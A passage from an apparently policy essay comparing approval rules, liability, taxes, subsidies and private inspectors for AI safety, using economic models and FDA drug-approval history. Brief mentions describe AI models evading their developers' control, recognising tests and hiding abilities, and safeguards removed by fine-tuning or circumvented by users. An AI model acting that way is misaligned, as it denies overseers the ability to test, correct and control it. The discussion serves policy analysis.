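Tsoy's model shows no such fall. Tsoy attributes the difference to the earlier paper's squared costs and simpler treatment of competition and bargaining. In Tsoy's model, every extra training example costs the same, so a firm tops up to its target however little the provider has done. Because the provider can already leave the rest to the firms, a weak floor gives it no new opportunity to do so.

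Which cost assumption is more realistic depends on the fault. A travel agency can collect its own customer conversations and train the chatbot to stop giving bad booking advice. If the underlying model tries to evade its operator's control, the agency can probably do very little, and each further improvement will cost it far more than it would cost the developer. The assumption of steeply rising costs seems more realistic for that kind of fault. Both papers are theoretical, and neither measures what companies did under an actual law.

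In Fast Company Middle East, Laufer considers a company that builds an application for clinical notes. If a law binds only that company, it does more safety work, but the developer of the underlying model may do less, and the product could end up no safer. This is a serious objection to laws that place most of the duty on such companies. It barely applies to an approval rule for frontier developers, because that rule sets a floor for the developer. In the example, a floor of 0.6 on the developer alone raises safety from 1.0 to 1.1 and costs the developer about 0.01.

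A developer-only rule has a different weakness. In Tsoy's model, downstream firms respond by cutting their own training, which is why safety stays at 100 when the provider has to supply 80. Downstream firms may also undo the developer's work. In both models these firms only add safety, but Laufer and colleagues note that fine-tuning, which is further training for a particular use, can weaken an AI model's safeguards. This happens especially with open-weight models, whose trained files anyone can download and change. Approval of the original AI model would be little evidence that the altered one is safe.

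### Companies may leave, and small ones may never start

If a safety floor is set high enough, companies would rather stop selling than meet it. In an example from Laufer et al., a regulator can require much more safety before either of two companies leaves if both share the duty. When only the developer faces a floor, it leaves once the floor exceeds about 1.37, which corresponds to a final safety of about 1.87. When the law makes the companies share the work equally, they stay until the required final safety exceeds 4.0, and neither earns less than it would with no rule if the requirement is 3.0 or lower.

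When a provider leaves, some of its customers may turn to open-weight models. Tsoy finds that safety investment is generally lower when firms rely on these, because no provider is paying for training that benefits all of them. Firms that had been doing part of the training themselves would make up the difference at their own expense, but if the provider had been doing all of it, the product would become less safe. A strict rule on commercial providers could therefore push firms towards less safe systems, unless it also covered whoever published the open-weight model. Even then, the regulator could not recall copies already downloaded.

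Restrictions may keep small companies out of the market. In the LessWrong post *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, Tabarrok (2024) compares proposals for AI permits with the US National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to study a project's environmental effects before they approve it. He argues that the cost of this process hurts Terraform Industries, a young energy company, far more than it hurts the oil company Shell. He also complains that the act, a victory for the environmental movement, now slows the move away from fossil fuels because it exempts oil and gas but not solar or wind farms.

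The comparison holds less well for safety standards than for company size. The environmental act requires a study, but an agency that finds serious harm may still approve the project. An approval rule with a real safety standard would block it. But proving safety does not cost proportionally less for a smaller company, so small firms would still be at a disadvantage even if the standard were good.

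It is less clear that losing small companies would reduce safety investment. In the earlier worked example, the rule raised a large developer's safety spending from about $0.09 billion to $1.5 billion. If ten new companies had each planned to spend $50 million on safety and all ten gave up, the loss would be $0.5 billion, about a third of the large developer's increase. Losing variety could matter more than losing the money, because one of the ten might have been trying a safer design that didn't interest the large developer.

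In Tsoy's model, safety can rise or fall when some downstream firms leave. Each remaining firm earns more and aims for a higher level of safety, but the provider has fewer customers who benefit from its training, so it may do less of it. An exit tends to raise the final level of safety when there are few firms to begin with and lower it when there are many.

The claim that paperwork uses up the safety budget is more plausible for start-ups that are short of cash than for frontier developers. If a start-up has $20 million to last until its first sale and spends $5 million on an application for approval, it has $15 million left for everything else, including safety work. A rich company has no such reason to cut back, because each dollar spent on safety still brings the same return as before.

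*Certified Safe* favours an approval rule, but it lists competition among five groups of challenges to the rule and accepts that only evidence can settle many of these challenges. Opponents usually cite evidence from medicine, where fewer new drugs reached the American market after Congress tightened approval in 1962.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who supports some kinds of AI regulation, worries that the largest companies won't face a real restriction. In a comment on Tabarrok's post, he wrote that policy was drifting towards tests and fixes, which companies could easily turn to their advantage. The result might be a pause for everyone except the big corporations that most need one. Both his worry and Tabarrok's can come true, because a rule that is cheap for a large developer may be too expensive for a small one.

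### A rule on release may come too late

A model can cause harm before anyone sells it. In *Why we should regulate AI before development*, published by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, its researcher David Janků argues that tests before release are necessary but not enough. If a developer finds its new model dangerous and withholds it, or a regulator refuses permission to release it, the model still exists and may leak or be stolen. Janků points to Meta's LLaMA, which spread in a way the company had not intended.

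Developers may also build dangerous models on purpose to test their safety methods. Janků compares this with gain-of-function research, in which scientists make a virus more dangerous to study it. Some safety research therefore creates new dangers inside the laboratory, so the amount of research a rule produces is an imperfect measure of its success.

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which began during OpenAI's internal testing, shows that an unreleased model can also do harm without anyone leaking or stealing it.

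An approval rule does little to reduce the risk that a model is stolen or used carelessly by the developer's own engineers, unless the regulator checks for these too. Without such checks, a developer loses sales if its release evidence is poor, but it won't be denied approval for weak security or careless internal use. It might even move security staff onto the application. The rule doesn't necessarily make theft more likely, because when a developer sells access to a model over the internet, the model's files stay on the developer's computers, where a thief can target them before or after release.

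Some of the research, such as methods that keep an agent within its limits, should help both when customers use the agent and when the developer's own engineers do. But a developer can show that a model gives safe answers without making its files any harder to steal.

Tests before release can also miss dangers that appear later. Centre for Future Generations gives several reasons:

- Users find weaknesses that testers missed. They got round ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release.
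- Further training can remove safeguards, in some cases for as little as $200.
- Extra software and tools can give a model abilities, such as hacking, that it lacked during the test.
- An advanced model might recognise a test and hide what it can do.
- An agent that goes on learning after release may change so much that the original test no longer describes it.

These are reasons to doubt any single test, whoever requires it. A regulator can address most of them by repeating the tests after release and monitoring how people use the system. A model that hides its abilities is harder to deal with, because it may do well on the later tests too.

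Janků proposes that governments act earlier by deciding which systems are too dangerous to build, requiring guarantees of safety before development starts, and cooperating internationally to reduce the pressure to race. Kokotajlo's minimum proposal, in the comments under Tabarrok's post, is less strict. Developers would tell the public what their internal systems can do, which would make a secret project much harder to hide. They would also publish their reasons for believing that their systems have the intended goals and limits.

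Both proposals deal with internal use better than a rule on release does, but they affect research differently. A company that needs permission to train a model has no finished model to test, so it must argue from smaller models or from theory. This could lead it to pay for basic research that a release test would never require. The rule could also require evidence that nobody knows how to produce, and the company may then give up and spend nothing. Public reporting carries less of this risk, but a company that must publish whatever it finds may avoid testing unless the law also specifies what it must test.

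### Which objections apply to every restriction

Better design can answer much of this criticism. A legislature can apply the safety floor to the developer as well as the downstream firm, which removes most of their opportunity to shift safety work onto others. It can also extend the rule to internal use, as the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would, although internal use is harder for inspectors to see than a public release. The claim that the market already pays for safety is mainly an argument against floors on everyday errors, especially floors set below what companies already achieve.

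It is harder to design a rule that avoids driving companies out of the market. Any rule strict enough to change a company's behaviour could make the company leave if it were stricter still. Companies will tolerate a stricter rule if the market is large or if several companies share the duty. The regulator still has to guess how strict a rule they will tolerate, because that depends on costs that the companies know best and have a reason to exaggerate. How much the risk of exit matters depends on whether the rule is meant to produce research or to keep dangerous systems off the market.

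Tabarrok also raises an objection that would apply even to a strict, well-placed rule. He argues that governments have little reason to prevent a global catastrophe, because most of the harm would fall outside any one country and after the next election, but strong reasons to build AI for military use. He points out that governments restricted civilian nuclear power while racing each other to build nuclear weapons. They might likewise slow AI companies down while building their own systems, perhaps with less interest or skill in making them safe. The financial argument for approval rules would not apply to these projects, because an army does not need sales revenue to pay for its research.

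Tabarrok also expected lawmakers to use the campaign for AI safety for other purposes. At a Senate hearing in May 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted Sam Altman's warning that superhuman AI might threaten humanity's existence, then suggested that Altman may have meant the effect on jobs. Tabarrok concluded that no government was ready to consider rules to stop AI systems from acting on their own against human interests. The bills of 2026 are evidence against that conclusion. The FRONTIER Act, which Congress has not passed, expressly covers models that evade their developers' control.

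One reader replied that companies are no better, because they care only about the next quarter's profit. Tabarrok answered that a retiring farmer won't exhaust the soil in his last season, because that would lower the price of the farm. Similarly, a company's value today reflects what investors expect it to earn in the future. This is a good answer about harm that the owners will eventually pay for, but it doesn't cover harm to strangers who can never collect damages. Tabarrok accepts that companies' incentives are badly wrong in important ways.

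Kokotajlo accepts that regulation often goes badly, but he compares it to surgery on a patient who is likely to die without it. In the same discussion, the AI researcher Richard Ngo replied to this kind of reasoning that people who expect disaster should take special care not to make things worse, since they may be mistaken. Ngo thinks the strictest proposals carry a significant risk of totalitarian government, or of governments making AI less safe than companies would have. The disagreement is largely about how dangerous AI is if nobody restricts it, which can't be settled by modeling safety spending.

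Dickens (2026), in *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations?*, would like an international ban on superintelligent AI until someone can prove it safe, but thinks lighter rules may be easier to pass. Whether to accept lighter rules in the meantime depends greatly on whom they bind. A low safety floor on the developer alone does not reduce safety in either Tsoy's model or that of Laufer and his co-authors. In Laufer's model, however, the same floor on downstream firms alone can leave the product less safe than no rule would.

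## The case for liability, taxes, subsidies and private inspectors instead

A government can make safety work more valuable to a company without deciding which products the company may sell. It can tax harm, let victims sue, or pay for part of the company's safety research. In the earlier worked example, the company's best level of safety spending depended on its stake and on the price of each reduction in risk. Taxes and liability raise the stake, while subsidies lower the price.

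The main argument for these instruments is that nobody yet knows what a safe AI system looks like, so a regulator may write the wrong requirements, while a company that pays for harm can choose its own way of preventing it. Bryan and Teodoridis (2024), in *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI*, note that the EU's first proposal for its AI Act, published in 2021, ran to more than 100 pages without mentioning large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots. They also describe how the US Atomic Energy Commission began in 1962 to accept applications only for "proven reactor concepts". Reactors cooled by ordinary water came to dominate the industry, although even then experts did not consider them the most promising design for safety or efficiency.

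### Taxing the harm

A Pigouvian tax equals the harm a product does to other people. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025) asked whether such a tax would lead a developer to decide correctly about releasing an AI system. Their mathematical model has two periods and one developer, which has already built its system. In the first period, the developer can release the system to everyone or only to a limited group. In the second, it decides again, using whatever the first release revealed.

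The tax works if the developer and the regulator agree about the risk, but not if the developer is more optimistic. Suppose, with invented figures, that a system is worth $10 billion to its users and that the developer can collect all of it through its prices. The regulator thinks there is a 15% chance that wide use will do $100 billion of harm to other people. The expected harm is $15 billion, so the system should stay off the market for now. The developer thinks the chance is 2%. If the government taxes harm after it happens, the developer expects to pay $2 billion, so it releases the system for an expected profit of $8 billion.

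The government could instead charge the $15 billion in advance, and the developer would then hold the system back whatever it believed about the risk. But the system may well be harmless, and a trial with a small group of users could show this. The regulator estimates an 85% chance that the system is safe, in which case releasing it would be worth $10 billion, so a trial that revealed the truth would be worth $8.5 billion. If the trial covered 1% of users, its expected net cost would be only $50 million. The developer values the same trial at $9.8 billion because it is more confident that the system is safe.

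This disagreement leads the developer to run too large a trial. In the model, a larger trial is more likely to produce useful information but exposes more people to harm. If quadrupling the number of testers doubles the chance of learning something, the best number of testers rises with the square of the information's value. The developer in the example would choose a trial about a third larger than the regulator wants, even if it paid tax on the regulator's estimate of the harm during the trial. The government could correct this only with a tax that depended on the developer's beliefs, and the developer would then pretend to be more worried than it was to pay less.

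Guerreiro and colleagues solve the problem by limiting the number of users. The regulator first either permits full release or sets a maximum size for the trial. After seeing the trial results, it either permits wide release or orders the developer to withdraw the system. Every developer that is more optimistic than the regulator wants a trial at least as large as the limit, so all of them run trials of the maximum size, and the regulator does not need to know what they believe. This combination of testing and approval achieves the social optimum. Guerreiro and colleagues reach the same conclusion in the latest version of the paper, posted in May 2026.

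A study of taxes therefore recommended a kind of approval rule, though the two instruments are more similar than they seem. In the second period, the best tax is either zero or the full price of the product, which amounts to permitting the product or banning it. Guerreiro and colleagues also note that a tax would work as well as their rule if it confiscated the revenue of any developer whose trial was not the right size.

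The developer in this model does not choose how much safety research to do, so the result is about releasing systems at the right time and only indirectly about safety investment. In an earlier version, revised in September 2024, Guerreiro and colleagues also let the developer choose how innovative to make its system. Testing and approval were not fully efficient in that version, because the developer could choose the wrong level of innovation before the regulator became involved.

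Two other assumptions favour the regulator. The model assumes that the regulator's estimate of the risk is correct, but a regulator that exaggerated the danger would keep useful systems off the market. It also assumes that withdrawing a system ends the harm, which is reasonable for a chatbot that runs on the developer's computers but not for an open-weight model that thousands of people have downloaded.

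### Taxing computing power

A government that cannot estimate harm could tax something it can measure, such as developers' purchases of computing power. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, modelled developers racing to build a new AI system. Each developer divides its computing between performance, which improves its chance of winning, and safety, which reduces the chance of a disaster that would hurt everyone. When computing costs more, developers buy less of it for both purposes, and whether safety improves depends on which cut has the larger effect.

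In the model, a developer's odds of avoiding disaster are proportional to S^α / P^(θβ), where *S* is the computing it uses for safety and *P* the computing it uses for performance. The exponent *α* sets how fast safety improves with computing, *β* does the same for performance, and *θ* measures how much harder it is to make a more capable system safe.

If a higher price for computing leads developers to halve both *S* and *P*, the odds of avoiding disaster are multiplied by 2^(θβ − α). More expensive computing therefore makes disaster less likely only if θβ is larger than α, which means that performance, weighted by how much it adds to the difficulty of safety, grows faster with computing than safety does. One sentence in the paper's introduction reverses this condition, but the abstract matches the formula.

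If a developer has a 90% chance of avoiding disaster and α and β are both 0.5, halving its computing raises that chance to about 93% when θ is 2 but lowers it to about 88% when θ is 0.5. The developer does half as much safety computing in both cases, so a tax that makes AI safer can also reduce the amount of safety work.

Jensen and colleagues computed each developer's best choice instead of assuming that developers halve everything. They found the same condition when the developers were identical. They checked their claims at many settings but did not prove them. A government would have to know *θ* to use the result, and Jensen and colleagues point out that researchers have studied how safety grows with computing far less than how performance does.

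They also considered selling cheap computing to one developer. A large enough subsidy makes disaster very unlikely, because rivals can no longer compete and the favoured developer can turn its attention to safety. A small subsidy can make disaster more likely by intensifying the race. Even when the subsidy goes to the more careful company, it often reduces safety if that company is only slightly more careful than its rivals, partly because a rival that falls behind takes more risks to catch up. A government could therefore do harm if it misjudged either the size of the subsidy or the differences between the companies.

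### Making companies pay their victims

Liability does not require the government to forecast harm, because a court measures the harm after it happens. The company pays damages and legal fees, which it can avoid by making its product safer.

The best-known evidence on how liability affects research comes from *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (Viscusi and Moore, 1993), which compared manufacturers' liability costs with their research spending and new products, using American data from 1980 to 1984. Higher expected liability costs were associated with more innovation when those costs were low to moderate, but with less when they were very high. At the average level of liability, these costs raised research intensity, usually measured as research spending divided by sales, by 15%. For example, a company's research spending would rise from $2.00 to about $2.30 per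 $100 of sales.

A likely explanation is that moderate liability encourages companies to redesign their products, while very high liability discourages them from launching new ones. But Viscusi and Moore counted all product research, including work unrelated to safety, so the 15% does not measure extra safety investment. Manufacturers in the 1980s also faced familiar kinds of lawsuit, whereas courts have decided few cases about harm done by AI. Medical device makers, which the next section covers, are a closer comparison because they face both liability and approval requirements.

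Viscusi later became more critical of the courts, writing in the Cato Institute's *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer* that awards are often excessive and unpredictable, especially for new products with uncertain risks, and that liability can therefore block inventions that would prevent accidents. The system is also expensive. Polinsky and Shavell (2010) reported that legal expenses average more than a dollar for each dollar that reaches the victim of a product accident. A developer's spending on lawyers may protect it from lawsuits without making its AI systems safer.

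Bryan and Teodoridis favour liability over bans when technology is uncertain, but they warn against making it too strong. Inventors receive only part of the benefit of a breakthrough, so if they must pay for all the harm, they will innovate too little. In their example, a company is choosing between two ways to build an AI model. The first has known benefits and harms, and little is known about the second. Heavy damages for the known harms may push the company towards the second, which could be just as dangerous and less useful.

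Liability has the same weakness as a tax on harm that has already happened. A developer that thinks the chance of a disaster is 2% will spend only as much on safety as a 2% risk justifies, even if the true chance is 15%.

#### When the harm is larger than the company

A company cannot pay more than it owns. Suppose a developer worth $50 billion runs a 1% risk of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the developer expects to lose only 1% of $50 billion, or $0.5 billion. A $1 billion safety programme that halved the risk would prevent $5 billion of expected harm but save the developer only $0.25 billion, so the developer would not pay for it. Doubling the damages would make no difference, because the developer would still have only $50 billion to lose.

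Guerreiro and colleagues studied this limit by assuming that a tax could not exceed the developer's revenue in the same period. A tax on actual harm then led to the wrong decision in both periods, even when the developer and the regulator agreed about the risk. Testing followed by approval still worked, because the regulator can withhold permission regardless of how much the developer can pay.

Mandatory insurance is meant to bring in an insurer that can pay more than the developer. If the law required $500 billion of cover in the example, a fair premium would be 1% of that, or $5 billion. The safety programme would halve the premium, saving the developer $2.5 billion, well above the programme's $1 billion cost. The developer would also pay before any disaster, while it still had money.

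This works only if insurers can tell a safer developer from a more dangerous one. If all developers paid the same premium, the safety programme would save its developer no money on insurance. Insurers usually estimate risk from past claims, but there is no record of AI catastrophes, so they would need much the same evidence as a regulator. An insurer would also need $500 billion in reserve or backing from other insurers. If nobody offered the cover, requiring developers to buy it would amount to a ban. Governments have sometimes intervened in such cases. Bryan and Teodoridis describe how the United States subsidised liability insurance for nuclear power through the Price-Anderson Act, which made the technology cheaper to develop. Such a subsidy helps an industry survive but weakens the incentive for safety that insurance is supposed to create.

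Courts could instead charge a company for the risk of a disaster when it causes a smaller accident, by awarding punitive damages on top of compensation for the victim's actual loss. Suppose a weakness in an AI system causes 100 small accidents for every $1 trillion disaster, and the developer could pay only $50 billion of the disaster's cost. A court would add a hundredth of the remaining $950 billion, or $9.5 billion, to the damages for each small accident. The developer could afford about five such awards, and after the first it would have a very strong reason to repair the weakness.

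The method works only if smaller accidents happen before the disaster and have the same cause. It would do little about an AI model that behaved well until it had the chance to do great damage. Judges would also have to estimate how many disasters to expect for each accident, and an estimate that was too high could bankrupt a fairly safe company.

### Paying companies to do safety work

Arbel (2026), a law professor at the University of Alabama, proposes in *Catalytic Regulation* to reward AI companies for safety work, mainly through tax credits and preferences in government purchasing. He accepts that the largest developers do not lack money, but wants to change how they divide it. OpenAI publicly promised a safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured at the time, but according to Arbel the team received only 1% to 2%. He compares his proposed tax credit to the Orphan Drug Act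 of 1983, which rewarded companies for researching rare diseases they had neglected.

The *AI Security Tax Incentives Memo* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), proposes a more detailed plan that would give companies a 25% tax credit for qualifying research. To qualify, a company would have to spend more than in the previous year, publish its findings where security allowed, and keep a public policy on how it handles dangerous models. Publication would let rivals use results that a company might otherwise keep to itself. Unlike a research grant, the credit would let the company choose its own projects.

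In the earlier worked example, a 25% credit on all safety spending, with no approval rule, would raise the developer's spending from about $0.09 billion to about $0.24 billion. The remaining risk would fall from 83% of its original level to 63%, at a public cost of about $60 million. To match the $1.5 billion that the developer spent under the approval rule, the government would have to cover 94% of the developer's safety spending, or about $1.4 billion. A modest credit is cheap and has a modest effect because the developer's accident losses are small to begin with.

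The rule about the previous year also matters. Suppose a company spent $100 million last year and planned to spend the same this year. If the credit covers its whole budget, spending one extra dollar earns it $25 million, nearly all for work it would have done anyway. If the credit covers only the increase, the extra dollar earns 25 cents this year but raises next year's starting point by a dollar. A company whose safety budget keeps growing would therefore lose those 25 cents a year later. A fixed starting point would avoid this, although the government would have to choose a fair one for companies founded later.

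#### Relabelling ordinary work

Any subsidy for safety research has to define safety research, and much ordinary product work could fit the definition. Training a chatbot to follow instructions more reliably improves the product, but a developer can also describe it as alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. ARI lists eight areas of qualifying research, including data privacy and AI governance, which covers oversight and risk management. If the company in the last example moved $50 million of existing reliability work into its safety accounts, it could report $150 million and collect $37.5 million without changing its research. It would still meet the rule requiring higher spending than last year, because its reported safety spending would rise.

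Arbel calls this the most serious objection to research subsidies, and adds that results on many safety tests rise with a model's general ability, which makes ordinary progress look like progress on safety. He replies that developers already spend as much as they want on capabilities, so it would be irrational to risk their reputations by diverting a modest subsidy to that work. But a company that relabels its existing work doesn't need to divert anything, because it collects the subsidy for what it was already doing. The audits and attestations that he and a co-author designed in a companion paper are a better defence. An auditor would still have to work out what the company would have done without the credit, which its accounts may not show.

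*Racing to Safety*, the companion paper by Eyal-Cohen and Arbel (2026), also proposes that the government penalize developers of unsafe systems by taking back their tax benefits and using the money for public safety work. A developer would then have more to lose by building a dangerous system, but the government would have to decide which systems were unsafe.

Arbel's incentives for customers need a similar decision. He suggests a tax credit of perhaps 10% for people and businesses that buy certified AI services, and priority in federal purchasing for developers with good safety records. Foreign developers would also have a reason to qualify, because customers could claim the credit on any certified product, wherever its developer was based. If certification were worth $1 billion to a developer, the formula from the worked example gives a safety budget of about $0.35 billion and an even chance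 of success. A developer that failed could still sell its system, so a strict standard would not drive companies out of the market. But customers who wanted to misuse an AI model could still buy an uncertified one.

Arbel would add prizes and public rankings, because engineers and companies also compete for prestige. He cites a voluntary US programme that recognises workplaces for safety, whose members have about half the average injury rate for their industries. Safer workplaces are probably more likely to join, so the figure does not show how many injuries the recognition prevented.

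### Hiring private inspectors

A government that lacks the expertise to judge AI systems could license private companies to do it. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) studies a proposal of this kind, in which the government sets safety targets, every AI company must use a licensed inspector to show that it meets them, and the inspectors compete for business. The FRONTIER Act's independent verification organisations would have a similar role. Supporters hope that competition will lead inspectors to invest in better tests, which would add private safety research outside the AI companies.

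Whether private inspectors work well depends on how the government pays them. In the mathematical model, an inspector can do superficial work, which never catches an unsafe company, or thorough work, which costs 1 unit more and catches one 60% of the time. AI companies can see how good their inspector is before deciding how safely to behave.

Bova and colleagues compare two ways of paying an inspector 1.2 units per company. Under a bounty, it receives the money only for catching an unsafe company. Under "vigilant incentives", it always receives the money but must return it if the government finds that it missed an unsafe company. The inspector's profits are then as follows:

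| Behaviour of AI companies | Bounty, thorough work | Bounty, superficial work | Vigilant pay, thorough work | Vigilant pay, superficial work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1.00 | 0 | 0.20 | 1.20 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only if the inspector is thorough | −1.00 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |

No bounty keeps thorough work profitable in this example. A bounty above about 1.67 would make it profitable as long as companies were always unsafe, but the companies would soon learn to behave well around thorough inspectors. Those inspectors would then catch nobody, earn nothing and stop investing in their tests, and the companies could go back to being unsafe.

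Vigilant pay rewards the inspector for deterring bad behaviour. If companies are safe only when the inspector is thorough, thorough work earns 0.20 and superficial work earns nothing. Bova and colleagues simulated inspectors and companies that copied their more successful competitors, and many inspectors, though not all, became thorough in the situations where society needed them most. Once companies are always safe, a superficial inspector earns 1.20 and a thorough one earns 0.20, so inspectors can grow careless again. Higher pay would keep more of them thorough, but they would also slow down companies whose work carried little risk.

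Vigilant pay also requires the government to find the violations that inspectors miss. The figures in the table apply only if it finds all of them. If it found only half, a superficial inspector would keep 0.60 on average, and the payment would have to rise from 1.2 to more than 2.0 for thorough work to pay better. Private inspectors can therefore add to a government's expertise but cannot replace it. For the most serious dangers, the government might not discover an inspector's mistake until a disaster happens.

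### Alongside an approval rule, or in its place

Liability can replace an approval rule where harms are frequent, easy to prove and small enough for the company to pay. If a travel agency's chatbot gives a customer bad booking advice, a court can order compensation, and a review before release would add delay with little benefit. Liability also covers harms that regulators did not anticipate.

Bryan and Teodoridis would use pre-release restrictions only for harms that are specific, foreseeable and preventable. Help with building a chemical weapon fits that description because a regulator can test for it and a developer can train its model to refuse. The threat of a lawsuit would be a poor substitute for the test, since the damages from a large attack could exceed everything the developer owned.

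The risk that an AI system escapes its developer's control is harder to classify, because it is foreseeable but not yet reliably preventable. Liability is weak here too, and an approval rule could keep the system off the market without producing the science needed to control it. A subsidy for research on control could still help, because a company can collect it before the research succeeds.

Subsidies can also reduce one of the main drawbacks of an approval rule, its effect on small companies. For the new company with $1 billion at stake in the earlier example, a 25% credit would raise safety spending from $0.35 billion to about $0.49 billion and the chance of approval from 50% to about 63%. The large developer's chance would rise only from 95% to 96%. With the credit, even the company with $0.5 billion at stake, which gave up under the rule alone, would seek approval, although its chance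 of getting it would be only 25%.

Arbel presents his rewards as preparation for stricter rules. Research that companies do for a tax credit could show regulators what to require, and courts could treat the best practices as the standard of reasonable care in negligence cases. He chose rewards partly because he saw little political support for mandates when he wrote in April 2026, three months before members of Congress introduced the FRONTIER Act. In another article, according to the summary on his AI Frontiers author page, he also backs taxation and a government right to pause AI as alternatives to nationalising it.

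An approval rule can also weaken liability if approval protects developers from lawsuits. A developer that can still be sued has a reason to keep looking for faults after its system goes on sale. That reason would largely disappear under such protection unless the regulator kept testing the system itself.

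## What drug and device approval did to private spending

Since 1938, American companies have had to submit evidence of safety to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling a new drug. The FDA has also overseen medical devices since 1976. The history of drug and device regulation can show whether companies pay for more safety work when a regulator controls access to the market, and how much such a rule discourages them from making new products.

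### How the law makes companies pay for evidence

In 1937 the drug company S.E. Massengill began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a common treatment for strep throat. Its staff had checked the flavour, appearance and smell, but not whether the liquid was poisonous. It contained diethylene glycol, a chemical used as antifreeze, and killed more than 100 people. *Certified Safe* reports that an American Medical Association laboratory was the first to test it for toxicity, after doctors had reported deaths. Congress responded with the 1938 law.

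An approval rule suits a case like this because chemists already knew how to find the poison, but Massengill had no legal duty to look for it. Once the law required evidence of safety, companies had to do work that Massengill had skipped before they could sell a drug.

The 1938 law still favoured the company if the regulator was slow. A company could start selling a drug if the FDA did not refuse it within the time allowed, which was at most 180 days, as the economist Sam Peltzman explained in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). Representative Gottheimer's proposed AI review would also favour the company if the regulator was slow.

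Congress changed the law in 1962 after thalidomide, a sedative, caused birth defects, mostly in Europe. The FDA had kept thalidomide off the American market under the existing safety rule, but some American doctors had received it for experimental use. The 1962 law removed the deadline, so a drug stayed off the market until the FDA approved it. The law also let the agency change or stop a company's tests on people, and it required proof that a drug did what its maker claimed.

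Companies usually produce this proof in three phases. In the first, they give the drug to a small group of people to look for side effects and find a tolerable dose. In the second, they look for signs that it works in patients. In the third, they compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in a much larger group. The company seeking approval normally pays for these trials. Governments pay for much of the earlier basic science, and for some trials that companies do not expect to be profitable.

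In return, the company can sell a product that rivals may not copy for some years. An American patent lasts 20 years, and since 1984 the law has restored part of the patent time lost in trials. It has also barred generic drug makers from relying on a new compound's trial data for about five years after approval.

The returns on an approved drug can attract a lot of research. *Comparison of Sales Income and Research and Development Costs* cites a count of 4,006 randomised trials of cancer drugs in 2017, about half of all pharmaceutical trials. It suggests that high returns on approved cancer drugs may have drawn research money away from other diseases.

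Most of this spending pays for evidence that drugs are safe and effective. A trial doesn't change the drug, but it makes medicine safer by showing companies which drugs to abandon and showing doctors what dose to give and which patients to warn. These safety gains come from choosing better among drugs that already exist.

### Fewer new drugs after 1962

Peltzman counted new chemical entities, which are drugs containing a compound that nobody had sold before. American companies introduced an average of 41.5 a year from 1951 to 1962 and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970, a fall of 61%.

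To find out how much of the fall was due to the law, he estimated how many drugs would have appeared without it. He assumed that companies want a certain number of compounds on the market, and that each year they close a fixed share of the gap between that target and what they already have:

new drugs = *k* × (compounds wanted − compounds available)

The number of compounds companies wanted depended on how many prescriptions Americans had bought and how much they had spent on doctors about two years earlier, because a drug took about two years to develop. Using data from 1948 to 1962, Peltzman estimated *k* at 0.67, so if companies wanted 30 more compounds than they had, they would introduce about 20 of them that year. The equation predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962, but companies introduced an average of 25 fewer.

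The decline may have begun before the law, however. The number of new drugs fell from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before Congress acted. Using his equation, Peltzman attributes nearly all of that earlier drop to market conditions and predicts a recovery. But he fitted the equation to only 15 years of data, including the years of the drop, so it would be expected to match them well. If 27 a year had become normal, the fall after the law would be about 40%.

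A comparison with Britain doesn't depend on the equation. The United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61, but only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71. This 54% relative fall may understate the law's effect, because most new British drugs came from companies that also sold in the United States, and the American rules may have led them to abandon some drugs.

#### Whether the missing drugs were any good

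A fall in new drugs would be welcome if the law had mainly removed useless ones. Peltzman checked this against evaluations by the American Medical Association. He counted a drug as doubtful if the evaluators questioned whether it worked, or if a cheaper drug seemed to work as well or better. He chose these criteria to count as many drugs as possible as doubtful. Of the 80 evaluated drugs from 1960–62, 16 were doubtful, compared with 9 of the 94 from 1964–70.

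The share of new drugs whose effectiveness was doubtful fell from 20% to about 10%. If the same shares held for all new compounds, about 7 fewer doubtful drugs and about 19 fewer effective ones appeared each year, so most of the missing drugs would have worked.

Peltzman thought an arbitrary limit on the number of new drugs might have had much the same effect. By his figures, the FDA did slightly better than such a limit would have, since the number of doubtful new drugs fell by about 80% and the number of sound ones by 56%. But the samples are small, and the difference could be due to chance. He also checked which drugs Illinois and California listed for their public assistance programmes. Neither state was more likely to list a drug introduced after the law than one introduced before it, and California was less likely to.

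Peltzman estimated that the net loss to patients was equivalent to a 5–10% tax on the $5 billion Americans spent on drugs each year. This estimate excludes unusually harmful and unusually valuable drugs, so it counts neither the benefit of preventing another thalidomide nor the loss of a breakthrough. He reported that his separate analysis of such drugs made the loss larger. The harm from delay also depends on what patients are waiting for. A later study, *Peltzman Revisited*, found unprecedented net benefits from the faster approval of vaccines in 2020.

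#### What happened to spending

Reason's *Spotlight* (1976) reported that Peltzman had also found that the law and the way the FDA enforced it had doubled the cost of developing a new drug. If each drug cost twice as much and companies introduced 61% fewer, their total spending on the drugs that reached the market would have fallen by about 22%. That total would have risen only if each drug had cost more than 2.6 times as much as before. An approval rule can therefore make companies spend more on testing each product while the industry spends less on development overall.

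The burden also affected who did the research. In *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs*, Grabowski and Vernon described regulation as a major factor in the rising costs and risks of drug development, and found that innovation had become more concentrated in large multinational companies.

This history may be weaker evidence against a safety rule than opponents of AI regulation suppose. The 1938 law was already a safety rule, and companies introduced about 40 new drugs a year under it. That number fell after Congress required proof of benefit in 1962, tightened control of trials and let regulators take unlimited time to decide. A rule based only on whether an AI model is dangerous would be more like the 1938 law. The FRONTIER Act's verification test, which weighs a model's risks against its expected benefits, would be closer to the 1962 law.

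### Why companies prefer treatments they can test quickly

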